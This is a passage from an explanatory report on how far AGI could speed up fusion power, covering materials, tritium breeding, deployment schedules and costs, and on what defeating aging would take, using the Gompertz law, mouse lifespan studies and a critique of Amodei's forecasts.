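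A TORAX simulation is only as accurate as the models inside it. Researchers often train a fast AI model to copy the results of a slow simulation, and the copy inherits the simulation's mistakes. When a simulation and an experiment disagree, researchers often can't tell which one is wrong, according to *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind based on interviews with 25 experts.

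In a disruption, the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and releases its energy into the machine, which can damage it. AI models can already identify past disruptions in recorded data with high accuracy, but according to Griffin and colleagues, predicting them on more powerful machines early enough to prevent them is an open problem.

Better data would help, and some already exist. JET ran for 40 years, until 2023, but most of its measurements are raw and unchecked, and much of the information needed to interpret them is in scientists' logbooks. Releasing the data may require agreement from all of JET's European partners. Griffin and colleagues propose publishing at least 30 percent of JET's experimental data by 2028.

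An AGI could probably clean and label the measurements quickly, which human physicists have had little time or reason to do, but it would need other people to give it access. Even with access, it would have far fewer examples than AlphaFold had, since the well-checked collections may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand plasma experiments. Many of these examples are also alike, because failed experiments are expensive and scientists have tended to choose safe settings.

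ITER describes fusion data as scarce, while Griffin and colleagues say that magnetic fusion has too much raw data. Both can be right, because existing tokamaks have produced enormous numbers of measurements, but none from a plasma that mainly heats itself. An AGI could predict how such a plasma behaves, perhaps accurately, but somebody would have to run one to check.

Once a fusion machine exists, plasma tests are quick, and they are the part of fusion where reasoning could save the most time. Many tokamaks can run twenty or more experiments a day, so a series of a hundred, each planned from the results of the one before, might take a week. An AGI that analyzed each result within minutes could learn a great deal in SPARC's first months.

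### Steel under neutron bombardment

In *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, Jacobs calls materials the most intractable obstacle. When a 14 MeV neutron hits an iron nucleus in the reactor wall, the recoiling atom can knock a thousand or more other atoms out of place. Most of them settle back within a few trillionths of a second, but some leave permanent gaps. Engineers measure the exposure in displacements per atom, or dpa. At 10 dpa, neutrons have knocked each atom out of place ten times on average.

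Fast neutrons also turn a little of the iron into other elements and release helium inside the metal. The helium collects in bubbles, which can make the steel swell and turn brittle. Today's nuclear power plants split atoms, and the neutrons they produce mostly have energies of only one or two MeV. Test reactors that split atoms can reach high dpa, but they usually produce tens of times less helium for the same number of displacements.

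Other tests have different limitations. Small generators make 14 MeV neutrons, but typically at rates thousands of times too low. Beams of heavy ions can reach 100 dpa within days, but they damage only a layer about a thousandth of a millimeter thick, too thin to show how a steel plate would crack. Proton beams penetrate further and are a useful compromise, and the laboratory that MIT opened in 2025 to test fusion materials relies on them. No existing source exposes thick samples to neutrons of the right energy at the dose a power plant would deliver.

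IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction near Granada in Spain, should fill much of this gap. An accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into a stream of liquid lithium and release neutrons with energies around those of fusion neutrons. Its builders aim to start experiments in the mid-2030s. The time that a sample must spend in the beam is

years = dose / (dpa per year at full power × share of the time running)

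The best positions in the facility should receive about 15 dpa a year at full power, or about 10.5 at the target of running 70 percent of the time. A plant's wall receives about 10 dpa a year at full power for each megawatt of neutron power per square meter. The table compares the beam with two plants that also run 70 percent of the time, a large one with 1 megawatt per square meter and a compact one with 2.5.

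| Dose | Years in the test beam | Years in the large plant | Years in the compact plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dpa | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 dpa | 4.8 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 dpa | 9.5 | 14 | 5.7 |
| 210 dpa | 20 | 30 | 12 |

European designers have considered building the first inner wall of their demonstration plant to withstand about 20 dpa, and its replacement to withstand 50. A wall that lasted the large plant's 30-year life would accumulate 210 dpa, and testing to that level would require 20 years in the beam. If experiments began in 2035, results for 50 dpa would arrive around 2040.

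An AGI couldn't make neutrons damage steel faster by thinking more, but it could reduce the number of tests needed. It could choose the most informative samples and design alloys that trap helium in tiny, harmless bubbles. It is unlikely to replace the tests with a simulation of every atom. Such a simulation advances in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating ten years would take about 3 × 10^23 steps. Approximations can skip most of these steps, but researchers then need measurements to check how the damage builds up and heals over years.

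Engineers could also build a stronger source. An earlier version of the Spanish project had two accelerators aimed at the same target, which would have roughly halved the waiting time. Engineers could instead accept walls that don't last. CFS has studied a plant whose inner vessel operators would replace regularly, so the steel would need to survive only a year or two. This design would shorten the test, but the replacements would require frequent shutdowns and create radioactive waste.

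### Making tritium

Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus, and a plant can't rely on buying replacements. It has to make them by surrounding the plasma with a breeding blanket, a thick layer that contains lithium:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium + 4.8 MeV

Making enough tritium is difficult because each fusion reaction releases only one neutron. Suppose 15 of every 100 neutrons escape through openings or end up in the steel. The other 85 could make 85 tritium nuclei, but the plant has used 100 and needs perhaps 105 to cover losses and decay. Designers therefore add lead or beryllium, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast one hits them. In this example, the extra neutrons would have to raise tritium production by about 24 percent.

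Much of this problem can be worked out on a computer, because the physics of neutrons passing through matter is well understood and simulations can follow billions of them one at a time. But a working blanket would make only a few percent more tritium than the plant needs, and some of the nuclear measurements and engineering details used in the calculation are uncertain by a similar amount. AGI could find better blanket layouts and identify the few measurements that would reduce this uncertainty most.

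Designers know much less about what happens to the tritium afterward. It has to leave the lithium, pass through pipes and pumps, and return to the plasma before too much of it decays or soaks into the steel. The blanket sits in a strong magnetic field, with intense heat on one side and coolant running through it. In a liquid-metal blanket, the field resists the metal's flow and can leave some regions too hot. Researchers can study each effect separately, but together they could cause failures that nobody has thought to simulate.

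Nobody has run a full breeding blanket. TechSpot reports that researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory. SPARC won't have a blanket, and ITER will carry only small test sections, which won't receive many fusion neutrons until the reactor starts using tritium. Unless someone builds a dedicated test machine, the first full blanket will probably run in the first power plant, which will depend on that blanket to keep operating.

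### Should developers build first?

Many physicists who expect fusion to work distrust the startups' promises. According to TechSpot, ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told the Financial Times that he expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most, too short to sell as electricity. Mohamed Abdou, a fusion engineer at UCLA, warns that a single failure in the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs.

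Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses. He expects the early plants to need about ten years of testing and puts commercial reactors nearer mid-century. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of fusion companies expect to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Companies that need investors have a reason to name early dates. Scientists at public laboratories have less to gain from doing so, though they may expect slower progress because they are used to the pace of public projects.

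The developers' best argument comes from CFS's magnets. Sorbom says that reviewers of the early SPARC design accepted its plasma physics and doubted only that anyone could build the magnets. CFS built a large prototype, tested it in 2021 and went on to produce magnets for SPARC. Sorbom is not a neutral source, but the tests did take place, and more years of analysis would probably not have settled the question as well. Pacific Fusion takes a similar approach, using many identical parts that it can make in quantity, and Helion has built seven successive prototypes.

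Building quickly should also work for plasma control, because each new machine produces results within months. It suits blankets too, since the most worrying failures may appear only when all the parts run together. Abdou has long argued for a machine dedicated to testing blankets, so he and the startups at least agree that fusion needs more hardware.

As the table shows, the steel in a compact plant would reach 50 dpa in about three years, sooner than a sample in the Spanish beam. A company could skip the beam and test the steel in the walls of its first plant. If the steel failed early, though, the company would lose the use of its plant for months, rather than just a small sample, and would need another three years to find out whether the next alloy was better.

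## How long would fusion take to supply much of the world's power?

Even if an AGI produced a working design for a fusion plant, with walls that last and a blanket that makes enough tritium, someone would still have to find a site, get a license, order parts, build the plant and test it. Builders would then have to repeat this hundreds of times before fusion mattered to the world's energy supply.

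A tenth of the world's electricity is a modest reading of "much of the world's power". The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, so supplying a tenth would take about 440 gigawatts of fusion plants running 80 percent of the time. That is slightly more than the capacity of all of today's fission reactors, which is just over 420 gigawatts according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development*. The plant that CFS plans in Virginia should deliver 400 megawatts, so the world would need about 1,100 plants of that size.

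### The dates that developers announce

Developers have announced 26 fusion power plants, which they aim to start between the early 2030s and the 2050s. This count comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *World Fusion Outlook 2026*, as reported in a Brazilian news article, Petronotícias' *AGÊNCIA INTERNACIONAL DE ENERGIA ATÔMICA VÊ AVANÇOS NA FUSÃO NUCLEAR*. The agency has been more cautious than the developers, warning that fusion reactors probably won't generate electricity until the second half of the century, according to World Nuclear Exhibition (2026), a trade fair.

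CFS wants its first ARC power plant on the grid in the early 2030s. It should produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power to deliver 400 megawatts of electricity. IBTimes Australia's *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* reports that a peer-reviewed study validated the plasma models behind the design in June 2026, but SPARC has yet to test them. CFS plans to start building ARC in 2027, as soon as SPARC has given good results, according to the Czech article *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* on Volny.cz.

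Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from the plant. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have now together bought more than half of its output, according to ABC Money's *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment* (2026). Fusion for Energy cautions that such agreements depend on technologies that have never delivered commercial electricity. The agreements show that large buyers want fusion power, but they are weak evidence about when it will arrive, because a buyer that pays only on delivery loses little if the plant is late.

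Helion promised in 2023 to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from 2028. In February 2026 its chief executive still spoke of getting reliable power onto the grid by then, according to *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment* in Power Magazine. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that by September Helion had changed its website, which had promised electricity from Orion, its first power plant, by 2028, to promise only undefined "initial operations" that year. An executive told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in 2028, and that full power would not come before 2029 or 2030.

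The contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply any electricity by then. Helion could face financial penalties for being late, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's *Nem elég az atom, már a Nap energiája is kell* (2026). Helion has lowered its goal for the Polaris prototype from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could achieve while using far more electricity than it recovers.

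Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work at all. In a paper Neuhauser describes, Timothée Nicolas calculates that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. In another, Karl Lackner argues that the fuel nuclei probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons in a power plant, a problem related to the one Rider studied. Helion replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and does so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because the company shares less of its research than its competitors do.

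Governments give later dates. China aims for commercial fusion by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants rules and support in place by 2034 so that companies can build the first European plants. The Commission also proposes two pilot facilities for testing plant technology, which should operate in the early 2030s, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap*. Public projects miss their dates too. ITER's first plasma has moved from 2025 to at least 2033, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*.

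### From a design to a working plant

Connecting a plant to the grid can take as long as building it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. CFS has therefore already applied for a connection with PJM, which runs the largest American electricity market. An AGI could do the engineering studies very quickly, but the grid may also need new lines and transformers. In the mid-2020s, large transformers took two to four years to arrive.

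Fusion plants should be easier to license than fission plants. According to *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant* (Shanahan, 2026), American regulators put fusion plants in the same category as particle accelerators and hospitals that use radioactive materials. Helion began work on its site in Washington State in 2025, and by June 2026 the state had granted the two licenses it needed to start on the generator building. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator took four years to license two new fission reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia.

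Some parts take years to make, so developers order them before they have permission to build. CFS has ordered 10,000 kilometers of superconducting tape for its ARC magnets from the Japanese company Fujikura, about twice as much tape as SPARC contains. Khaleej Times reports that deliveries could begin in one to two years, and that Fujikura is expanding its manufacturing to fill the order. CFS won't disclose how much tape each ARC plant needs, but if one plant used the whole order, 1,100 plants would need 11 million kilometers.

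Construction times vary widely. CFS began building SPARC's site in 2021, originally hoped to run the machine in 2025 and now expects to start it in 2027. That would be about six years for a machine without a turbine or a blanket, although it is also the first of its kind. Among fission plants, Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took a little over three years from first concrete to grid connection in 1996. Vogtle's first new reactor took ten years, and Flamanville 3 in France took seventeen.

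The slow projects suffered from unfinished designs, inexperienced crews and faulty work that had to be redone, not from ignorance of nuclear physics. An AGI could help a great deal with the designs by working out every pipe and weld before construction began. It might bring most projects close to the Japanese time, but human crews would still need years for the pouring, lifting and welding.

The last step is commissioning, which took about nine months at Vogtle's first new reactor, from loading fuel to entering commercial service. The first fusion plants would probably take much longer, but a proven design should take no more than a year.

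### What happened with fission

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago showed that fission power was possible in principle by running the first controlled chain reaction. In 1954, a Soviet reactor became the first to supply electricity to a grid. World capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 1960 to 17 in 1970 and 300 in the late 1980s, doubling every two and a half years in the 1960s and every three and a half years on average over the whole period. Fission first supplied a tenth of the world's electricity in the early 1980s, about forty years after Fermi's experiment.

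A determined country could go faster. In 1974 France got about 8 percent of its electricity from fission, and after the oil crisis its government ordered dozens of nearly identical reactors. By the late 1980s fission supplied about 70 percent.

Elsewhere, growth slowed sharply. Reactors became more expensive, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power. In 2025 builders connected only three reactors to the grid while seven closed for good, according to the World Nuclear Association. Builders began work on eleven more, nine of them in China and two in Russia. Tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would eventually require building reactors about six times as fast as now.

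Fusion might avoid some of this history. A fusion plant can't have a runaway chain reaction, and its waste should stay dangerous for a much shorter time, so it may face less opposition and lighter rules. Demand for electricity could also be much stronger in a world full of data centers.

In other ways fusion starts from a worse position than fission did. Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium that his team stacked in a few weeks, while a tokamak needs superconducting magnets, a vacuum and a plasma hotter than the Sun's core. Early fission power also benefited from military spending on bombs and submarines. And a new fusion plant needs tritium made in another reactor, whereas a fission reactor can start with uranium from a mine.

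### Tritium for the next plant

Producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms of tritium. A plant with the same fusion power as ARC, 1.1 gigawatts, would burn about 49 kilograms a year if it ran 80 percent of the time. The world's civil supply comes mostly from Canadian-designed fission reactors that use heavy water. In 2022 the journalist Daniel Clery reported in *Science* that the available stock was about 25 kilograms. That would fuel such a plant for about six months. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock that size loses about 1.4 kilograms a year even if nobody uses it.

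The civil stock is therefore useful mainly for starting the first plants. A plant needs a starting stock because its plasma burns only a small part of the tritium that goes in. Pumps remove the rest, and other equipment purifies it and sends it back. Abdou and colleagues (2021, *Nuclear Fusion*) modeled this cycle and found that a plant with 3 gigawatts of fusion power needs about 11 kilograms to start if 2 percent of the injected tritium burns and processing takes four hours. If 5 percent burns and processing takes one hour, it needs less than 5 kilograms. The starting stock is proportional to fusion power, so an ARC-sized plant would need about 4 kilograms in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

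The breeding ratio is the amount of tritium a plant makes for each unit it burns. At the 1.05 assumed earlier, a plant only keeps itself supplied, but anything above that can help to start another. The time it takes one plant to save up enough for a second is

doubling time = starting stock / (yearly burn × (breeding ratio − 1.05))

| Breeding ratio | Yearly surplus | Doubling time with a 4 kg starting stock | With a 1.8 kg starting stock |
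|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1 kg | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.15 | 4.9 kg | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

A ratio of 1.15 is near the top of what designers expect from a practical blanket. Small differences in the ratio matter a great deal, because a plant's surplus is the small difference between the tritium it breeds and the tritium it burns. If 20 kilograms of civil tritium were available, it could start five plants that need 4 kilograms each. Going from five plants to 1,100 takes 7.8 doublings, or about 32 years at the lower ratio and 6 at the higher one.

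Reliability matters as well, because tritium keeps decaying while a plant stands idle. Abdou and colleagues found that a plant running less than 10 percent of the time could never make enough tritium to fuel itself. They are reasonably confident that a plant could make enough only if it runs more than half the time, which the first plants may not do.

There are ways around a tritium shortage. The United States already makes tritium for weapons by putting rods containing lithium into a commercial fission reactor, and governments could do this on a larger scale for fusion. A fusion plant could also start on deuterium alone, which produces a little tritium when it fuses, and slowly build up a stock. Helion wants to avoid using tritium as fuel, but it would have to make helium-3, which is also scarce.

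### Would fusion be worth building?

According to Petronotícias, FusionX, which tracks fusion investment, estimates that private companies have raised $21.9 billion so far. They may need another $80 billion over the next twenty years to reach commercial use. That averages $4 billion a year, less than the $4.5 billion they raised in the twelve months to July 2026, so the total looks attainable if investors stay interested.

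Building the plants would cost far more. Green Building Africa reports on a model that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2025. In the model, fusion could supply up to half of the world's electricity by 2100 if plants cost 2,800 dollars per kilowatt in 2050, and a tenth if they cost 11,300 dollars. At those prices, 440 gigawatts would cost between 1.2 and 5 trillion dollars.

EUROfusion, a consortium of European laboratories, is less hopeful about fusion's share. In its study for the 2026 report, fusion supplies anywhere from a few percent to 15 or 20 percent of the world's electricity by the end of the century. That share depends more on how fast builders add plants than on when the first ones open.

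The table below compares fusion with other sources. For fusion and fission, it spreads the price of each plant over 30 years at 7 percent interest, assumes the plant runs 80 percent of the time, and adds 20 dollars per megawatt-hour for operation, repairs and fuel. The solar figures are published averages. The International Renewable Energy Agency put power from new solar farms at 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2024, and the research group Ember calculated in 2025 that adding enough batteries to move half of the output into the night would raise this to 76 dollars.

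| Source | Price per kilowatt | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, low estimate | $2,800 | $52 |
| Fusion, high estimate | $11,300 | $150 |
| Fission, typical for China | about $3,000 | $55 |
| Fission, Vogtle | about $16,000 | $204 |
| Solar | | $43 |
| Solar with batteries | | $76 |

On these assumptions, fusion would have to cost less than about 4,900 dollars per kilowatt to beat solar with batteries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fusion, since those batteries can cover a night but not a dark winter month. Cost also depends heavily on who builds the plant. American and Chinese fission reactors use much the same physics, but a kilowatt of capacity costs about five times as much in Georgia as in China.

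AGI could make fusion cheaper, but it would make the alternatives cheaper too. If it halved all construction costs, the ranking in the table would hardly change. Solar panels and batteries may even benefit more than fusion, because factories already make them by the million and can adopt improvements quickly. A fusion plant that boils water also needs turbines, cooling and a large building, which would still cost money even if the fusion machine were free.

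Fusion would still have advantages where winters are dark or land is scarce. A 400-megawatt fusion plant would produce as much electricity in a year as roughly 40 square kilometers of solar farms. Fusion would become more attractive if energy demand rose so much that people no longer wanted to give up the land for solar. Otherwise, people might build only a few fusion plants even if AGI had shown them how.

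### Three schedules

The three schedules in the table below are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts. Each starts when a design has been shown to work and ends when fusion supplies a tenth of today's electricity. All three assume that buyers want the plants, that developers order parts while they wait for permission, and that 20 kilograms of tritium are available to start five plants. The number of plants then doubles 7.8 times, at a rate limited by construction or tritium supply, whichever is slower.

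The first schedule, present practice, assumes a construction time between those of the fast and slow fission projects, and growth at fission's average rate from 1960 to the late 1980s. The second assumes that a perfect design halves the time for permission, brings construction time close to Japan's best, and lets the industry grow as fast as fission did in the 1960s. In the third, construction and industrial growth are ten times faster than in the second, but permission and commissioning are not.

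| Step, in years | Present practice | Perfect design, human builders | Perfect design, construction ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, license and grid connection | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction of the first five plants | 7 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Commissioning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Builders' doubling time | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Growth to 1,100 plants, breeding ratio 1.15 | 27 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| **Total, breeding ratio 1.15** | **39** | **26** | **9** |
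| **Total, breeding ratio 1.07** | **44** | **38** | **35** |

If humans build the plants, repeated construction takes up most of the time, which agrees with EUROfusion's finding. A perfect design would save about five and a half years on the first plants and nearly eight years on the growth that follows.

When construction is ten times faster, tritium becomes the bottleneck. At a breeding ratio of 1.07, building faster saves only about three years, because builders would spend most of their time waiting for fuel. At 1.15, the total falls to nine years, and a plant that needed only 1.8 kilograms of tritium to start would cut it to a little over five. The builders' doubling time of three months is also a very strong assumption, because the factories that make tape, steel, turbines and transformers would all have to grow at that rate. That probably requires robots that build more robots.

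Even in the fastest schedule, the first five plants start running almost three years after the design is proven. *AI 2027* allows less than two years between the first superintelligence and commonplace fusion power, including the time needed to find and prove the design. Governments could shorten the wait by preparing sites and grid connections in advance, or by letting construction begin before the paperwork is complete. If they removed the two years for permission, the first five plants could run within a year of a proven design, but they would supply only about 0.05 percent of the world's electricity.

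## What would defeating aging take?

Fusion engineers know what a working plant has to do, even if they can't build one yet. Nobody can write a similar specification for a cure for aging, because researchers still disagree about what goes wrong in an old body and in what order. But they can calculate how large an effect a treatment would need, because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, a pattern known as the Gompertz law.

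### How the risk of death grows

The English actuary Benjamin Gompertz published the law in 1825. As a formula, it reads:

yearly risk at age x = yearly risk at 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

In the richer countries of Europe, about 6 in 10,000 people aged 30 die within a year. The formula then gives a yearly risk of death of 0.8 percent at 60, 4.6 percent at 80 and 11 percent at 90. By this formula, people who reach 30 would die at 81 on average, which is close to the actual age. The formula works best between about 40 and 90. Demographers disagree about whether the risk keeps rising as quickly after 90.

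Halving the risk of death at every age would be an enormous medical achievement, but it would add only about eight years of life. Everyone would have the risk of a person eight years younger, and that risk would still double every eight years, so gaining another eight years would take another halving. In general, dividing the risk by f adds about 8 × log₂(f) years.

Curing a disease has the same kind of effect. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in these countries. Removing a quarter of the risk of death at every age adds 8 × log₂(1/0.75), or about three years. The gain is small because a person saved from cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old heart, brain and immune system.

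The table applies the formula to people aged 30.

| Change from age 30 onward | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| No cancer | 84 |
| Half the risk at every age | 89 |
| No cancer, heart disease or stroke | 91 |
| One-tenth of the risk at every age | 107 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years | 117 |
| Risk doubles every 25 years | about 150 |
| Risk never rises | about 1,700 |

Curing diseases one by one lowers the risk of death, but the risk still doubles as often as before. Slowing aging makes the risk double less often, which matters far more in the long run. The last row assumes that accidents, violence and suicide, which cause many of the deaths at 30, stay as common as they are now.

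The benefit of stopping aging also depends on when it stops. If a 60-year-old's risk of death never rose again, remaining life expectancy would increase from 24 years to 124. For an 80-year-old it would increase only from 10 years to 22, because a constant risk of 4.6 percent a year is still high. Giving an 80-year-old centuries of life would require reversing aging.

The law also shows how fast medicine would have to improve to reach longevity escape velocity. A person's risk of dying rises by about 9 percent with each year of age. To cancel this, medicine would have to lower the risk at every age by about 8 percent every year. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) put the required rate at about 10 percent and argued that the first treatments wouldn't have to be perfect. If they lengthened healthy life by 30 percent, the first patients would gain about twenty years, during which researchers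 could develop better ones. This works only if the treatments help people who are already old.

### What has worked in mice

The most reliable evidence on anti-aging drugs comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Three laboratories test each drug at the same time, in both sexes and in mice of mixed ancestry. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, the laboratories use enough mice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. Many other studies use a single inbred strain or compare treated mice with unusually short-lived ones. A drug can then appear to slow aging when it only prevents an illness common in that strain.

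The program has tested 62 drugs, and about a quarter of them lengthened life, mostly in males, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent organ transplant rejection, works in both sexes. It blocks a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 the program found that rapamycin lengthened life even when treatment began at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. At least twelve other groups have tested it in mice, and *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible drug of its kind.

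Another approach is to remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In 2016 Darren Baker and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic genetically engineered mice so that a drug would kill many of these cells, and the mice lived longer. Drugs that kill senescent cells in ordinary mice have had weaker effects on lifespan, and one of them, fisetin, did not extend it in the Interventions Testing Program.

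The most ambitious approach is partial reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four proteins can turn an adult mouse cell into a stem cell, which can become almost any type of cell. The process also removes many signs of age. Freethink reports that researchers used such a technique to make cells from a 114-year-old almost indistinguishable from those at the very start of life. But a heart made of stem cells could not beat, and stem cells can form tumors. Partial reprogramming therefore exposes cells to the proteins only briefly, or to only some of the proteins, in the hope of making the cells younger without changing their type.

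| Treatment in mice | Age at start | Gain in median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin, high dose | 9 months | 23% in males, 26% in females |
| Rapamycin, high dose | 20 months | 9–11% in males |
| Acarbose, a diabetes drug | 4 months | 22% in males, 5% in females |
| Genetically engineered removal of senescent cells | 12 months | 24–27% |
| Two drugs that kill senescent cells | 24–27 months | about 6% |
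| Partial reprogramming by gene therapy | 29 months | about 7% |

Researchers often report the last two results as gains in remaining life, which sound much larger than gains in total lifespan. In the reprogramming study, which was small, treated mice lived a median of 18.5 weeks after treatment, compared with about 9 weeks for untreated mice, so their remaining life doubled. But they were already 124 weeks old when treated, so their total lifespan increased by only about 7 percent.

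The rapamycin result at 20 months comes from *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension*, which compared three schedules. In males, three months of treatment raised median lifespan about as much as treatment for the rest of life. If people responded similarly, a few years of treatment might be enough, but nobody has shown that.

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent with limited ill effects. The program's record doesn't support this. The program tests mice, and its gains of around 25 percent are in median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died. It measures maximum lifespan by the age at which 90 percent have died, which rose by 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males in the 2009 rapamycin experiment. Rapamycin also had side effects in mice, including cataracts and damage to the testes.

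Other laboratories have reported larger gains. But *Sex-specific insights into drug-induced lifespan extension and weight loss in mice*, which reviews 373 experiments with 134 compounds, notes that most of the top results come from outside the program and await independent confirmation. Some of these results date from the 1950s. The best recent support for Amodei came in 2025, after his essay, when Gkioni, Partridge and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that rapamycin combined with trametinib, a cancer drug, extended the lives of mice by about 30 percent. If another laboratory can repeat that result, it reaches the lower end of his range.

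Even a reliable result in mice may not carry over to people. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, said in Popular Mechanics' *Is the Hack to Human Longevity Within Reach* (2023) that mice are short-lived for their size, so extending their lives is fairly easy. He compared humans to the naked mole rat, which is about as small as a mouse but can live for more than 30 years. Humans may already have evolved much of the benefit that these drugs provide in mice.

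Growth hormone is a rare case where mice and people can be compared directly. Mice whose bodies can't respond to it live much longer than normal. Some people in Ecuador have the same defect, and they rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't seem to live longer than their relatives.

### Amodei's century in a decade

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on the history of its tools. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most of them let biologists measure living things more broadly or change them more precisely. One example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times faster, and that most other progress in biology and medicine follows from them.

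He gives three reasons for expecting high returns to intelligence here. First, a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes generally. Third, successful projects are often small and look unpromising at first, so ingenuity seems to matter more than money.

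Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, but Amodei thinks most are independent and researchers could work on hundreds at once. He therefore estimates that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10 years.

He is very skeptical of a century of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which would be at least as fast on average. The difference is that some steps have to happen one after another. If those steps took four years, for example, a one-year program could not finish them, but a ten-year program could, while running an enormous number of projects in parallel.

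A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for those years. A much smarter AI might need fewer rounds of experiments, but it would still need some.

The history of CRISPR only partly supports Amodei. In 1987 biologists in Japan described strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew what they did. In 2005 researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Laboratory tests confirmed in 2007 that the system helps bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and in 2012 researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool. For much of those 25 years, the databases lacked the viral sequences needed for the comparison, so a brilliant reader might have saved several years but not all 25.

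New tools also take time to become treatments. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in late 2023, eleven years after scientists introduced the editing tool. But Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that treatments with large effects get through trials faster.

His forecast of a lifespan of about 150 depends on the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He thinks another century of progress, compressed into a decade, could double it again. He admits that slowing aging differs from curing diseases, but he trusts the trend to continue.

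Repeating the twentieth century's 35-year gain would bring life expectancy only to 110, though, not 150. Much of that gain also came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, and can't be repeated. By the Gompertz formula, reaching 150 would require either cutting the risk of death at every age 400-fold or slowing aging to about a third of its present rate. Only the second looks remotely achievable, and it would be a new kind of medical progress.

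Biology doesn't clearly rule out living to 150. SuperAge's *What stops us from living to 200* describes a model in which the only cause of aging is mutations, the errors that build up in cells' DNA. People in the model could live to between 146 and 194. The liver never fails, because it can replace its cells. The brain and heart mostly can't, so they limit how long people live. If the model is right, living for many centuries would also require repairing or replacing brain cells, which none of the treatments in mice has come close to doing.

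### Is life expectancy reaching a limit?

The demographer Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that the rise in life expectancy would slow down. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues examined ten of the world's richer populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a news article about the study, reports that on average only 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born now in these places are expected to reach 100. The highest figures, in Hong Kong, were 12.8 and 4.4 percent.

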